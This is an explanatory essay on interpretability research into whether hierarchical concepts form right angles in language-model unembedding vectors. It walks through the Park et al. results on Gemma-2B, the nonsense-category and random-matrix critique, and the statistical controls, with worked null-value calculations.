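In a third heatmap, made from shuffled unembeddings, the similarity between siblings disappears, but the cosines between parents and children, and between grandparents and grandchildren, remain. This is because the parent's word list includes the child's words, so the two averages share some vectors. For mean estimates of random vectors, the expected cosine is the square root of the child's share of the parent's list. A child with 300 of its parent's 1,000 words would have a cosine of about 0.55 with the parent, even if the words were arbitrary.

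Shared words can't raise the similarity between siblings that have no words in common, so the similarity between mammals and birds in the real model must come from the vectors themselves. Among the WordNet results, this is the one that shuffling most clearly distinguishes from an effect of the method. It shows that related words have related vectors, which people have known about word vectors for more than a decade.

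This similarity raises the scores of words from sibling categories, and exact concept vectors would not have it. Suppose that the mean estimates for "bird" and "mammal" have the same length and a cosine of 0.5. The average mammal then gets a ratio of 0.5 on the "bird" vector, where a bird should get 1 and a mammal should get 0 under Theorem 4. Park and colleagues do not report the cosines of individual pairs as numbers, so the size of the effect in Gemma-2B is unclear.

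### The angles in the theorem

To test statement (a), Park and colleagues computed the cosine between the parent's vector and the child-minus-parent vector for each noun synset. The values are close to zero throughout the hierarchy. The cosines between successive steps down the tree, which test statement (d), are also close to zero.

With mean estimates, the child's vector is the average of the child's words, so the cosine is zero exactly when that average has a ratio of 1 on the parent's vector. For mammals and animals, this means that the average score on the "animal" vector is the same for mammals as for animals. A negative cosine means that the average for mammals is lower. Statement (a) therefore concerns only one average per child. It does not require all mammals to have the same score or non-animals to have a score of zero, so it is a far weaker condition than the existence of an exact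 "animal" vector.

Park and colleagues repeated the tests for verbs. Most verb synsets also have vectors that recognise held-out words, and the cosines for (a) and (d) are again near zero. The verb hierarchy is shallow, so only about 200 synsets have a parent to compare with, and only about 100 also have a grandparent.

They also ran the noun tests on LLaMA-3-8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model, and describe the findings as largely analogous. LLaMA-3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, half the size of Gemma's, and just over 400 noun synsets pass the filter. Its vectors have 4,096 numbers, so it has about 31 tokens per dimension, compared with 125 for Gemma-2B. LLaMA-3 is therefore closer to the extreme case in which every list has an exact vector and right angles are automatic, though it is still far from it.

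The cosines are far from zero when a random concept replaces the real parent, and also when the unembedding vectors are centred but not whitened. Shuffled unembeddings give cosines near zero when the parent and child directions are estimated from shared words, but not when they are estimated from separate words. The real unembeddings give cosines near zero in both cases.

Park and colleagues tested only (a) and (d) this way across the hierarchy. The evidence for (b) and (c) is a set of plots for the animal example. WordNet's own categories below "animal" were too unfamiliar to use here, so they had ChatGPT-4 write lists of animal and plant words, divided the animals into mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects, and inspected the lists by hand. They then projected all 256,000 tokens onto a plane spanned by two vectors.

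For (b), one vector is animal and the other is bird minus mammal. For (c), they are animal minus plant and bird minus mammal. In both planes the two vectors look perpendicular, and the words of each category cluster around the expected point. A three-dimensional version shows a triangle with corners at mammal, bird and fish, at a right angle to the animal vector. All these plots use vectors estimated from the full word lists, so the words that cluster in them were also used to estimate the vectors.

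The missing test of (b) matters little, because (b) follows from (a) when (a) holds for both children.

Statement (c) also claims that "plant" is perpendicular to bird minus mammal, even though "plant" is not a parent of "bird" or "mammal". This requires birds and mammals to be equally unlike plants, on average. The results for (a) don't guarantee this, so the support for (c) comes from a single hand-checked example in one model.

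### Single tokens, the output layer and two models from 2024

The lists contain only words that the model stores as one token, which excludes "blue whale" and any rare animal whose name the model splits into pieces. Many of the more specific WordNet concepts have such names, so the filter removes much of the lower part of the tree. The vectors also come only from the output layer. Park and colleagues point out that their technique does not extend to the model's internal layers, because whitening uses the unembedding vectors.

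Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B were small models even when they came out in 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the whole WordNet test on a newer model. Nava and Wyart also used WordNet and a language model's unembedding vectors in 2026, but their model was Gemma-2B and they tested their own predictions. A repeat would take little compute, since it needs only a model's unembedding vectors and vocabulary, which the developers of open-weight models publish.

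## Do made-up categories show the same pattern?

Some early readers suspected that the right angles had little to do with animals. Golechha and colleagues tested this by running Park's public code, with the same settings, on cases where they thought the pattern should disappear. They tried a set of emotions, a set of nonsense categories, and a random matrix in place of Gemma's unembedding vectors. The plots looked much like the originals each time, and the researchers concluded that the right angles appear almost everywhere, including where they should not.

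The critique began with *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, which tested the emotion and nonsense categories. A commenter replied that Euan Ong was already running similar experiments and suggested comparing notes. Ong became a co-author of the longer December 2024 version, which added the random matrix experiment and a mathematical argument about high-dimensional spaces.

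### How to read the plots

The critics' experimental evidence consists of plots, which are easy to misread. Each two-dimensional plot shows the plane spanned by two concept vectors, such as those for animal and mammal, as in Park and colleagues' original plots. Grey dots mark the vocabulary, and coloured dots mark the words on the lists.

The animal and mammal vectors are far from perpendicular, so they cannot both serve as axes. The horizontal axis runs along the animal vector. For the vertical axis, the code takes the mammal vector and subtracts the part that lies along the animal vector. The remainder is perpendicular to the animal vector whatever the two vectors are, so the right angle between the axes is not evidence about how the original vectors are related.

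Only the ends of the two concept vectors can provide evidence for statement (a). The animal vector ends on the horizontal axis. If (a) holds, the mammal vector ends directly above that point, because the step from one to the other is vertical. In the earlier example with animal = (2, 0, 0) and mammal = (2, 1, 0), the two ends lie at (2, 0) and (2, 1) in the plot. If the step had a cosine of −0.2 with the animal vector, it would lean about 12 degrees to the left. Park and colleagues call a cosine of that size highly nontrivial in a space with so many dimensions, but a reader could easily overlook the lean among thousands of scattered dots.

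The dots instead show where the words on a list lie and whether they are close together. In the original plot, the mammals cluster at the upper right, which looks like a success because a mammal should score high on both "animal" and "mammal".

### Nonsense lists and an untrained matrix

To test made-up categories, Golechha and colleagues asked ChatGPT for five lists of about 100 unrelated words each. One list begins with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The five lists together are the parent concept, and each list is a child. The plot for the parent and one of its lists has the same layout as the plot for animals and mammals. Golechha and colleagues concluded from this that the right angles hold for completely random concepts too.

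They made the same comparison for a second kind of plot. Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, by a polytope whose corners are the concept vectors. Three alternatives give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron, both examples of the simplest polytopes, called simplices. The nonsense categories also formed a simplex.

This result was bound to happen, because any three points that do not lie on one line form a triangle, so we learn nothing about the words from finding one. In his reply under *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Park said the paper's contribution was instead to give concept vectors a length, from which the polytopes follow. He added that, according to the theory, the words of each category should be concentrated at its corner, though in practice they are slightly dispersed. That prediction could fail,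 but it has to be tested on words that were not used to place the corners.

In the third experiment, Golechha and colleagues kept the animal lists but replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one, whitened in the same way. In such a matrix, the vector for "dog" is no closer to the vector for "horse" than to the vector for "car". The plots again showed the right angles and the polytopes, so they concluded that neither pattern emerges during training.

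### The words that set the axes

Sheridan Feucht, an interpretability researcher, questioned both the original plot and the critics' version in a comment on the December post. The animal vector comes from a list that includes all the mammals, and the mammal vector comes from the mammals alone. The mammals must land at the upper right because the axes were computed from those same words. The nonsense plot has the same flaw, since its horizontal axis comes from all the random lists and its vertical axis from one of them, so Feucht saw no reason to expect it to look different.

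Feucht assumed that the plots used WordNet lists, but Park and colleagues used lists from ChatGPT. The objection holds either way, since the animal list includes the mammals in both cases. Feucht also wondered how the figure could show orthogonality when "mammal" is not at a right angle to "animal" in it. Statement (a) concerns the step from animal to mammal, so it does not require "mammal" itself to be at a right angle to "animal".

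A rough calculation shows how strongly the choice of axes affects the plot. Suppose the vectors of all the nonsense words are unrelated, and we use mean estimates with 100 tokens from each of the five lists. Whitened tokens in Gemma-2B have an average squared length of 2,048, so the average of 100 unrelated tokens has a squared length of about 20.5 and a length of about 4.5. Each word contributes one hundredth of that average, which is enough to put the word about 4.5 from the centre in the average's direction. The table gives the expected positions in the plot.

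| Words | Average horizontal position | Average vertical position |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 tokens of the first list | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| The 400 tokens of the other four lists | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| The rest of the vocabulary | 0 | 0 |

Individual words scatter around these averages by about 1 in each direction, so the first list would form a separate cluster at the upper right even though its words have nothing in common. Because both averages are 2.0, the end of the child's vector is also directly above the end of the parent's, as statement (a) requires. This happens only because the parent's list contains the child's. The same calculation applies to the untrained matrix, whose vectors are unrelated by design. The plots would therefore almost certainly show this pattern for both real and invented categories.

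The distance from the centre is more informative than the shape. If 100 words shared a component that made up 5% of each word's squared length, their average would lie about 11 from the centre instead of 4.5. A commenter under *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* worried that ChatGPT's words might not be random enough and drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary instead. These random sets still formed simplices, but they lay closer to the centre than the animal sets, and the two-dimensional plot was less crisp than the critics' own. The commenter gave no figures, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the view that real categories have longer vectors than arbitrary ones.

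The worry about ChatGPT's choice of words was reasonable. "Toaster", "penguin", "banjo", "avocado" and "umbrella" are all everyday English nouns for things people can picture, while most of Gemma's tokens are not English nouns. So the parent in the nonsense experiment is probably a real category, something like "familiar object or creature", and only its division into five lists is arbitrary. A cleaner test would draw tokens at random, as the commenter did, and also compute the axes from some of the words and plot the rest. Unrelated words would then fall into the grey cloud around the origin, while animals should stay near their corner.

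### Are joy and sadness at right angles?

The emotions experiment tested how the method handles opposites, using meaningful categories rather than made-up ones. ChatGPT supplied word lists for joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* argues that joy and sadness are opposites, so their vectors should point in roughly opposite directions. A plot of all the emotions looked acceptable to the critics, but when they plotted the joy words in the plane of "sadness" and "all emotions", the words clustered around zero on the sadness axis. The critics took this as a sign that the method makes even opposites orthogonal.

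The original caption said that the sadness vector was orthogonal to sadness minus joy. Park replied that the plot could not show this, because the critics had never estimated a joy vector. The plane came from the sadness words and the full set of emotion words, so it held no information about the direction of "joy". Park estimated both vectors from the critics' own lists and reported two cosines:

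- sadness and joy: 0.22, an angle of 77 degrees
- sadness and sadness minus joy: 0.68, an angle of 47 degrees

The second figure shows that the caption is wrong, since a right angle would have a cosine of 0, but it shows little else. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give 0.71, so a value near 0.7 is normal for concepts that have little to do with each other. The cosine would be 0 only if the joy vector contained the whole sadness vector, as a child's vector contains its parent's. None of Park and colleagues' four statements predicts that, because joy is not a kind of sadness.

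The first figure partly supports the critics' wider complaint. The vectors for joy and sadness have a cosine of 0.22, so they are slightly aligned rather than opposite. That cosine is about ten times the typical size for two unrelated vectors in 2,048 dimensions, which suggests that joy and sadness share something, presumably that both are emotions.

Whether this is a fault depends on what one expects of a "sadness" vector. By Theorem 4, every word not on the sadness list should have a dot product of zero with it, including "bliss" and "car". Clearly negative scores for joy words would count against the theory. In an email exchange with the critics, Park and colleagues argued that some contexts should make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so their vectors should not be expected to be anti-correlated. A text ending with "the strongest emotion I have ever felt was" would be one such context.

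The critics replied that they were still concerned about steering. Golechha and colleagues want a single direction that makes a text sadder when you move along it and happier when you move back. Park's cosines show why the sadness vector alone is unsuitable for this. Together they imply that the joy vector is about 0.88 times as long as the sadness vector, so an average joy word scores roughly 0.2 on the sadness vector, where a sadness word scores 1. Subtracting the sadness vector would therefore lower the scores of joy words a little too, and they would fall relative to words like "car". In Park and colleagues' framework, the right tool is joy minus sadness, which raises the scores of joy words and lowers those of sadness words. This direction works both ways, but finding it requires estimating two concepts.

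The plot also cannot show whether joy is the opposite of sadness, because the vertical axis leaves out whatever sadness shares with emotions in general. With mean estimates and six lists of equal length, the average of all the emotion words lies on the horizontal axis, so the other five emotions must average one fifth as far below that axis as the sadness words lie above it, whatever the words mean. Joy would look like an opposite only if it lay well below anger, fear, surprise and disgust, and the critics did not plot that comparison. Their lists are also loose, since "displeasure" and "disdain" each appear under both anger and disgust.

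In the December version, the critics changed their wording to ask whether individual joy tokens should be so uncorrelated with sadness, a question that does not require a joy vector. They do not report Park's two cosines.

### Did the critics answer the new controls?

The experiments establish that readers cannot use the published plots to distinguish a real hierarchy from an invented one. This is a serious criticism, because the plots were the most persuasive part of the June 2024 preprint, and Park conceded that the preprint had lacked baselines. The critics provide much less evidence about the general claim about hierarchies. They tested one set of emotions, one set of nonsense categories and one untrained matrix, with no held-out words. They did not report the cosine between a parent and the step to its child, or the distribution of such cosines over many invented hierarchies.

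Park and colleagues came closer to such a test with the shuffled unembeddings they added in October 2024. Park explained in his reply that shuffling in effect invents concepts while keeping the lists nested. After shuffling, a child might consist of "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent might add "France", "scientist" and "diamond". This repeats the nonsense experiment for every noun synset in the hierarchy and measures a cosine for each.

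Shuffled unembeddings also give cosines near zero when the parent and child vectors share words, which supports the critics. But when the words for each vector are drawn separately, only the real unembeddings keep cosines near zero, which weakens the critics' case. One critic wrote under the September post that Park and colleagues had shared "much better random shuffling controls".

In their December post, Golechha and colleagues argue that most of the measurements match the near-orthogonality one should expect by default in a space of 2,048 dimensions. They do not discuss the random-parent control or the separately drawn words, and they refer to the polytope plot by its number in the June preprint, which was later revised. Their mathematical argument could still explain some of the results, but it is about typical vectors, and they did not check it against the cases where the controls gave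 different results.

Golechha and colleagues still call the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces" in their abstract for the April 2025 blog track of the International Conference on Learning Representations. On their conference poster, they say that "completely random concepts follow the exact same geometry" and repeat the claim that even opposite concepts show the orthogonality, although Park had measured a cosine of 0.68 where a right angle would give 0. They don't mention the October controls in either the abstract or the poster.

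## What result would unrelated vectors give?

Golechha and colleagues' mathematical argument is that random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and that whitening makes a model's unembedding vectors behave much like random directions. On their conference poster, they write that whitening makes "almost everything almost orthogonal". If so, a right angle is the null value, the result expected when the structure being tested for is absent, and we would learn nothing about animals from finding one in Gemma-2B. Both claims are largely correct, but the four statements are about differences between vectors, and for two of them unrelated vectors do not give right angles.

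### Random directions in 2,048 dimensions

The cosine between two vectors of length 1 is their dot product. Rotating the space doesn't change the angle between them, so we can place the first vector along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, so if its direction is random, each square averages 1/n by symmetry. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√n.

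The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n. For Gemma-2B, with n = 2,048, this is 0.022, which puts a typical angle within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle. For LLaMA-3-8B, with n = 4,096, it is 0.016. Low-dimensional intuition is misleading here. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) illustrates this with random vectors in three dimensions, where every cosine between −1 and 1 is equally likely.

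In 2,048 dimensions, only about six in a million pairs of random directions have a cosine beyond ±0.1. A set of 256,000 random vectors, as many as Gemma has tokens, contains about 33 billion pairs, and the largest cosine among them would be about 0.15. The proof in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* uses randomly constructed vectors because large cosines are so rare among them.

### The six letters again

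Golechha and colleagues' case of six tokens in six dimensions shows what perpendicular word vectors do and do not imply. The letters a, b and c are "bleggs", and the letter a alone is a "lant". As printed, their formulas add up the vectors of the letters on each list:

- blegg = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- lant − blegg = (0, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0)

The dot product of blegg with lant − blegg is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, and the cosine is −2 / (√3 × √2) = −0.82, so statement (a) fails. Golechha and colleagues write that the dot product is zero. Using averages instead of sums gives 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, as they intended.

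The sum points in the right direction but is three times too long. By Theorem 4, the dot product of a concept vector with each of its words must equal the vector's squared length. For the sum, the dot product is 1 and the squared length is 3. For the average, both are ⅓. Statements (b) and (c) hold with either version, because neither involves subtracting a parent from its child.

The slip does not affect their conclusion, but perpendicular letters alone do not make the dot product zero. If blegg is still the average of a, b and c, and a false child contains only the letter d, the dot product of blegg with d − blegg is 0 − ⅓ = −⅓, and the cosine is −0.5. Statement (a) holds for lant because its one letter is also on the blegg list.

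Centring the six vectors in the example makes them add up to zero, so they cannot all be perpendicular to one another. After whitening, each pair has a cosine of −0.2. Statement (a) still holds exactly for the averages.

Golechha and colleagues then argue that in a model with more tokens than dimensions, the statements would mostly hold, with errors of about 1/√n. Their argument requires whitened tokens to be nearly perpendicular.

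### What whitening guarantees in a real model

A commenter on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* wrote that maximising orthogonality is "pretty much exactly" what whitening will try to do. A short calculation shows in what sense this is right.

Whitening gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 along every direction. For any vector u of length 1, the average of (u · g(y))² over all tokens y is therefore 1. Let u point in the direction of "dog", and suppose that every token has the same length, which must then be √2,048. The dot product u · g(y) is √2,048 times the cosine between "dog" and y, so

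2,048 × (average squared cosine) = 1.

The average squared cosine between "dog" and the vocabulary is 1/2,048, exactly the value for random directions. No arrangement of equally long vectors in 2,048 dimensions has a lower average over all pairs, so whitening makes the vocabulary as orthogonal as possible on average. If the lengths differ, the result still holds for an average that weights each token by its squared length.

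Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that real token vectors differ in length in the output layers of four families of open models. They also scaled every token vector to length 1 and measured the average squared cosine without whitening. This average fell roughly in proportion to 1/n as the models became wider, though the data are noisy. Trained models seem to spread their tokens out to some extent even without whitening.

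The guarantee covers an average over the whole vocabulary, so related words can still have high cosines with each other. For "dog", the squared cosines with all 256,000 tokens add up to 125, of which "dog" itself accounts for 1. If "dog" had a cosine of 0.3 with each of 300 other animal words, those words would add only 27 to the total. Whitening allows this, but which words are similar depends on what the model learned.

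Two concept vectors can also have a high cosine when their tokens are nearly orthogonal, because each concept vector combines many tokens. Suppose that 1,000 animal words all have a cosine of +0.022 with one another, so any single pair looks like two random directions. If we split the words into two lists of 500 and average each list, the dot product of the two averages is 0.022 L² for tokens of length L. The squared length of each average is (1/500 + 0.998 × 0.022) L², or about 0.024 L², so the cosine between the two averages is 0.022/0.024, or about 0.92.

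The averages are nearly parallel because the small cosines between tokens all have the same sign and add up, whereas for unrelated words they would cancel. So nearly perpendicular tokens give nearly perpendicular concept directions only when the words on the lists have nothing in common, as with Park and colleagues' shuffled unembeddings.

### The null value of each statement

We can now ask what each of the four statements would give if the concept vectors had nothing to do with one another. The values below are calculations from the definitions. Let every concept vector have length 1, and let all of them be exactly perpendicular, which random directions in 2,048 dimensions nearly are. Four dimensions are enough:

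animal = (1, 0, 0, 0), mammal = (0, 1, 0, 0), bird = (0, 0, 1, 0), and a fourth vector (0, 0, 0, 1), which serves as plant in (c) and as organism in (d).

**(a)** Mammal − animal is (−1, 1, 0, 0). Its dot product with animal is −1 and its length is √2, so the cosine is −1/√2, or about −0.71.

**(b)** Bird − mammal is (0, −1, 1, 0). Its dot product with animal is 0.

**(c)** Animal − plant is (1, 0, 0, −1). Its dot product with bird − mammal is 0.

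**(d)** Animal − organism is (1, 0, 0, −1), and mammal − animal is (−1, 1, 0, 0). Their dot product is −1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is −1/2.

Random directions are only nearly perpendicular, so the values vary slightly. The number after the ± sign in the table is the standard deviation for 2,048 dimensions.

| Statement | Value in the theorem | Null value for unrelated vectors of equal length |
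|---|---|---|
| (a) parent against child minus parent | 0 | −0.71 ± 0.01 |
| (b) parent against the difference of two children | 0 | 0 ± 0.02 |
| (c) difference of two parents against the difference of two children | 0 | 0 ± 0.02 |
| (d) one step down the tree against the next | 0 | −0.50 ± 0.01 |

In (a) and (d), the parent vector appears on both sides of the comparison with opposite signs, so the cosine is negative unless the child contains a matching component that offsets the subtracted parent. In (b) and (c), the two sides have no vector in common.

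Near-orthogonality in high dimensions therefore explains (b) and (c) but not (a) and (d). Golechha and colleagues write that a result must be clearly smaller than 1/√n to beat the baseline. That standard is fair for (b) and (c) alone. For (a), the baseline is −0.71, so a cosine of 0.05 would be far from what unrelated vectors give.

Even (b) can be informative if we already know that the mammal and bird vectors each have a large component along the animal vector. Statement (b) then requires the two components to be equal, and high dimensionality does not make them equal. The objection from high dimensions is still strongest against (b) and (c), which have the least evidence behind them.

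### What the random-parent control shows

The random-parent control keeps each child's vector but replaces the real parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosines for (a) then move far from zero. Replacing both parent and grandparent also moves the cosines for (d) far from zero. Park and colleagues infer that high-dimensional geometry alone does not produce the right angles they found for real parents. Nava and Wyart repeated the control for (a) in Gemma-2B and also found cosines well away from zero.

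The inference is correct, but unrelated vectors must give this distance from zero. The control shows that a real child's vector contains a component matching its parent's, and that a randomly chosen concept does not supply one. It does not show why, because a real parent differs from a random one both in meaning and in having the child's words on its list, and those shared words alone can give the two vectors a common component.

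We can work out how large the shared component must be. Let the parent's vector have length 1 and the child's have length r, and let t be the dot product of the two. Then t is the fraction of the parent's vector that the child's vector contains: 0 for unrelated concepts and 1 for an exact hierarchy. The dot product of parent with child minus parent is t − 1, and the squared length of child minus parent is r² − 2t + 1. The cosine in (a) is therefore

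(t − 1) / √(r² − 2t + 1).

| Child's length relative to parent's | t = 0 (unrelated) | t = 0.5 | t = 0.8 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −0.58 | −0.36 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.45 | −0.25 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.24 | −0.13 | −0.05 | 0 |

The same cosine of about −0.2 could come from a child slightly longer than its parent that contains nearly 80% of the parent's vector, or from a child four times as long that contains very little of it. Two random directions would almost never have a cosine of −0.2, but the right comparison for (a) depends on the lengths of the vectors, which Park and colleagues' plots of the cosines do not show. A long child vector makes the test easier to pass, and narrow concepts tend to have longer vectors than broad ones.

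Even a randomly chosen parent probably has something in common with the child, because every concept in the test is a list of English nouns. A random draw will also sometimes pick a close relative. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.2, the value for (a) is −0.63 instead of −0.71. The control should therefore produce a spread of negative values.

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which compares how different models arrange concepts, reports an average cosine of about 0.72 between parent and child and about 0 in (a), across layers and pairs from WordNet. For a single pair with these values, the parent's vector would be 0.72 times as long as the child's, and the child's vector would equal the parent's plus a perpendicular part. Unrelated vectors of the same two lengths would have a cosine of 0 with each other and −0.58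 in (a). The near-zero cosine in (a) is therefore not a case of all vectors being orthogonal to each other, since the parent and child vectors are far from perpendicular.

### The intervention results against a random direction

The same reasoning weakens the evidence from the experiment in which Park and colleagues added vectors to the context embedding. Adding "animal minus plant", scaled to length 1, hardly changed the average odds of mammals against reptiles, but a random direction would have changed them about as little.

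Adding a random vector of length 1 changes the log odds between two unrelated tokens of average length by 0 ± 1.41. A fixed direction gives the same spread across pairs of random tokens. Park and colleagues measured spreads of 1.22, 1.54 and 1.14 for their three child contrasts.

Two of the measured spreads are smaller than 1.41, which could mean that the added vectors were slightly more neutral than a random one. But mammals and reptiles are related, so their tokens probably differ less than unrelated tokens do, in which case a random vector would also give a smaller spread.

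The averages are no better as evidence. A random direction typically changes the average log odds between two groups by 0.022 times the distance between the groups' average vectors. Park and colleagues do not report these distances for the child contrasts, but their results for the parent contrasts indicate the scale. A projection onto a direction cannot be longer than the vector itself, so the averages for plants and animals must be at least 5.1 apart, and those for scientists and contestants at least 14.4. If the averages of two child groups were 10 apart, a random direction would typically change their log odds by 0.22. The measured changes of 0.06, 0.38 and 0.15 are about that size.

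A random direction would also give roughly zero for plants against animals, where Park and colleagues measured 5.13, so the vectors they added clearly affect their own word pairs. They did not include a comparison in which the child contrast should change. For instance, adding "mammal minus plant" should raise the odds of mammals against reptiles. If it raised them a lot while adding "animal minus plant" left them almost unchanged, the near-zero change would be evidence that the animal vector is neutral between kinds of animal.

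## Does the pattern arise because parent and child share words?

The random-parent control removes both the related meaning and the shared words, so we can't tell from it which one produces the right angle in statement (a). All of a child's words are also on its parent's list, which Park and colleagues call set inclusion. They isolate the effect of set inclusion by shuffling the unembeddings, which destroys the meaning but keeps each child's list inside its parent's.

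In their example, the child's words are "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the parent's list has those words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent vector stays close to zero for such lists, and so does the cosine for statement (d). So if both vectors are computed from the whole lists, a near-zero cosine for animals and mammals is no evidence that the vectors reflect meaning.

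### Why shared words produce a right angle

Park and colleagues explain the result with a short proof for the mean estimate. They treat the shuffled vectors as random, with each of the 2,048 coordinates drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1. Such vectors are almost perpendicular and have squared lengths close to 2,048.

For the six-word example, the averages are:

- parent = ⅙ (dog + sandwich + running + France + scientist + diamond)
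- child = ⅓ (dog + sandwich + running)
- child − parent = ⅙ (dog + sandwich + running) − ⅙ (France + scientist + diamond)

Different words are perpendicular, so only the products of each word with itself contribute to the dot product of the parent and the difference (child minus parent). "Dog", "sandwich" and "running" each contribute ⅙ × ⅙ × 2,048, or about 57. "France", "scientist" and "diamond" each contribute about −57, so the total is zero.

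The sizes of the lists do not matter. Suppose the child has A words and the parent has those plus B others. Every word has a weight of 1 / (A + B) in the parent. In child minus parent, each child word has a weight of B / (A(A + B)) and each other word has a weight of −1 / (A + B). The A child words together contribute 2,048 × B / (A + B)² to the dot product of child minus parent with the parent, and the B other words contribute −2,048 × B / (A + B)², so the two cancel.

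Every word on the parent's list enters the parent's average once, with the same weight, so every word has the same dot product with that average, and so does the average of any subset of the list. Theorem 4 requires all animal words to have the same dot product with the "animal" vector. Averaging alone creates this equality for the words used in the estimate, even if the words are unrelated.

The cancellation requires vectors of similar length. If a child holds half of its parent's words, and the squared lengths of those words' vectors are 10% above the average for the parent's list, the cosine would be about 0.1 instead of 0. Real token vectors vary in length, so the shuffled cosines should scatter somewhat around zero.

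The proof does not apply exactly to the LDA estimates Park and colleagues used to measure the cosines, but the difference should be small for shuffled vectors. The words on a shuffled list vary about equally in all directions, so the shrinkage formula should move their covariance matrix almost all the way to a multiple of the identity. The LDA estimate would then nearly equal the mean estimate.

This result supports Golechha and colleagues' claim that the orthogonality is trivial, but for a different reason. They attribute it to high dimensionality, which makes unrelated words perpendicular. However, unrelated concept vectors of equal length give a cosine of −0.71 in (a), and including the child's words in the parent's set raises it to zero.

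### An identity that holds for any vectors

Part of the pattern doesn't even depend on the vectors being random. Suppose that each of a parent's words belongs to exactly one of its children. Let p be the parent's average, let c₁, c₂ and so on be the children's averages, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the children's shares of the parent's words. The parent's average is then the weighted average of the children's averages, p = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …, and therefore

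w₁ p·(c₁ − p) + w₂ p·(c₂ − p) + … = p·p − p·p = 0.

For mean estimates, the dot products in statement (a) always average to zero over a complete set of children if each child is weighted by its number of words. This holds for any model, trained or untrained, and for any way of dividing the list.

For example, let one child have the words (4, 1) and (2, −1), and let the other have the single word (0, 3). The children's averages are (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the parent's average is (2, 1). The dot product of the parent with child minus parent is 1 for the first child and −2 for the second. Weighted by the number of words in each child, these sum to 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0, so (a) holds on average over the words even though neither child satisfies it.

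The cosines for a set of siblings must therefore lie on both sides of zero or all equal zero. Only their spread is informative, so a mean cosine near zero over many children is not evidence for the theorem. Park and colleagues rightly plot a value for each synset, but they don't report a number for the spread.

The identity is only approximate for the paper's word lists. The paper drops synsets with fewer than 50 tokens, but their words stay on the parent's list as an extra child that the plots do not show. A word with two meanings can also belong to two siblings, and LDA estimates are not plain averages.

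The same caution applies to *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, which represents each concept by the average of its members in 44 vision and language models. For four of the models, including Gemma-2B and an image model, the paper plots the distribution of the cosines for (a) across many parent-child pairs. All four distributions are symmetric and centred on zero. If a parent's members include those of its children, this result largely follows from the identity.

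Shared words would also explain why the steps from a parent to two of its children have an average cosine of −0.30 in the paper. When a parent has k children of equal size, the k steps add up to zero, and if they are equally long, their average cosine with one another must be −1/(k − 1). Four children would give −0.33 whatever the concepts were. In the paper's control, an unrelated concept replaces the parent, and the cosine for (a) drops to −0.71, which is again the null value. But like random parents, this control removes both the related meaning and any shared members, so it can't separate their effects.

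### Splitting the word lists

Park and colleagues recognised that set inclusion could explain their result, so they added a second version of the test. For each synset, they independently drew a random 70% of the tokens and computed the concept vector from those tokens only. In these split-word estimates, "dog" might be used to compute the mammal vector but not the animal vector.

The cosines stay near zero with the real unembeddings. With the shuffled ones, they shift to about −0.2, and those for (d) also become clearly negative. Park and colleagues conclude that the right angle "does indeed reflect the semantic structure". Nava and Wyart repeated the test on Gemma-2B with the same kind of 70% draw and again found cosines near zero for the real vectors but not for the shuffled ones.

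The difference between real and shuffled vectors is therefore well supported. To interpret it, we need to know why the shuffled cosines move to −0.2.

### Where the −0.2 comes from

Suppose a parent has 100 words, a child has 50 of them, and all the word vectors are random. The parent's estimate uses 70 words, and the child's uses 35. On average, 24.5 of the child's 35 words are also among the parent's 70, so the split removes only part of the overlap.

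The average of the parent's 70 words, treated as unrelated vectors with a squared length of 2,048, has a squared length of 2,048 / 70, or about 29.3. The average of the child's 35 words has a squared length of about 58.5. Only the 24.5 shared words contribute to the dot product of the two averages, which is 24.5 × 2,048 / (70 × 35), or about 20.5. The dot product of the parent vector and the difference vector (child minus parent) is then 20.5 − 29.3 = −8.8, and their cosine is −0.24.

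The average of random words has some length only because the words' accidental features do not cancel completely. Multiplying the parent's vector by itself includes all of this sampling noise. The child's vector contains only the noise from words in both samples, so it does not contain the whole parent vector. With the whole word lists, all of the child's words are also in the parent's estimate, and this shortfall disappears.

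For any list sizes, if the child has a fraction f of the parent's words, the expected cosine is

−0.43 / √(1.43 × (1.43/f − 0.57)).

Here 1.43 is 1/0.7, and the other two constants also follow from the 70% draw.

| Child's share of the parent's words | Expected cosine, whole lists | Expected cosine, separate 70% draws |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | −0.33 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.24 |
| 20% | 0 | −0.14 |
| 10% | 0 | −0.10 |

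A child with about 38% of its parent's words would have a cosine of −0.2, so sampling noise alone can explain the shift. The formula for (d) is similar, and gives an expected cosine of −0.27 if each list holds half the words of the list above it and −0.10 if each holds a tenth.

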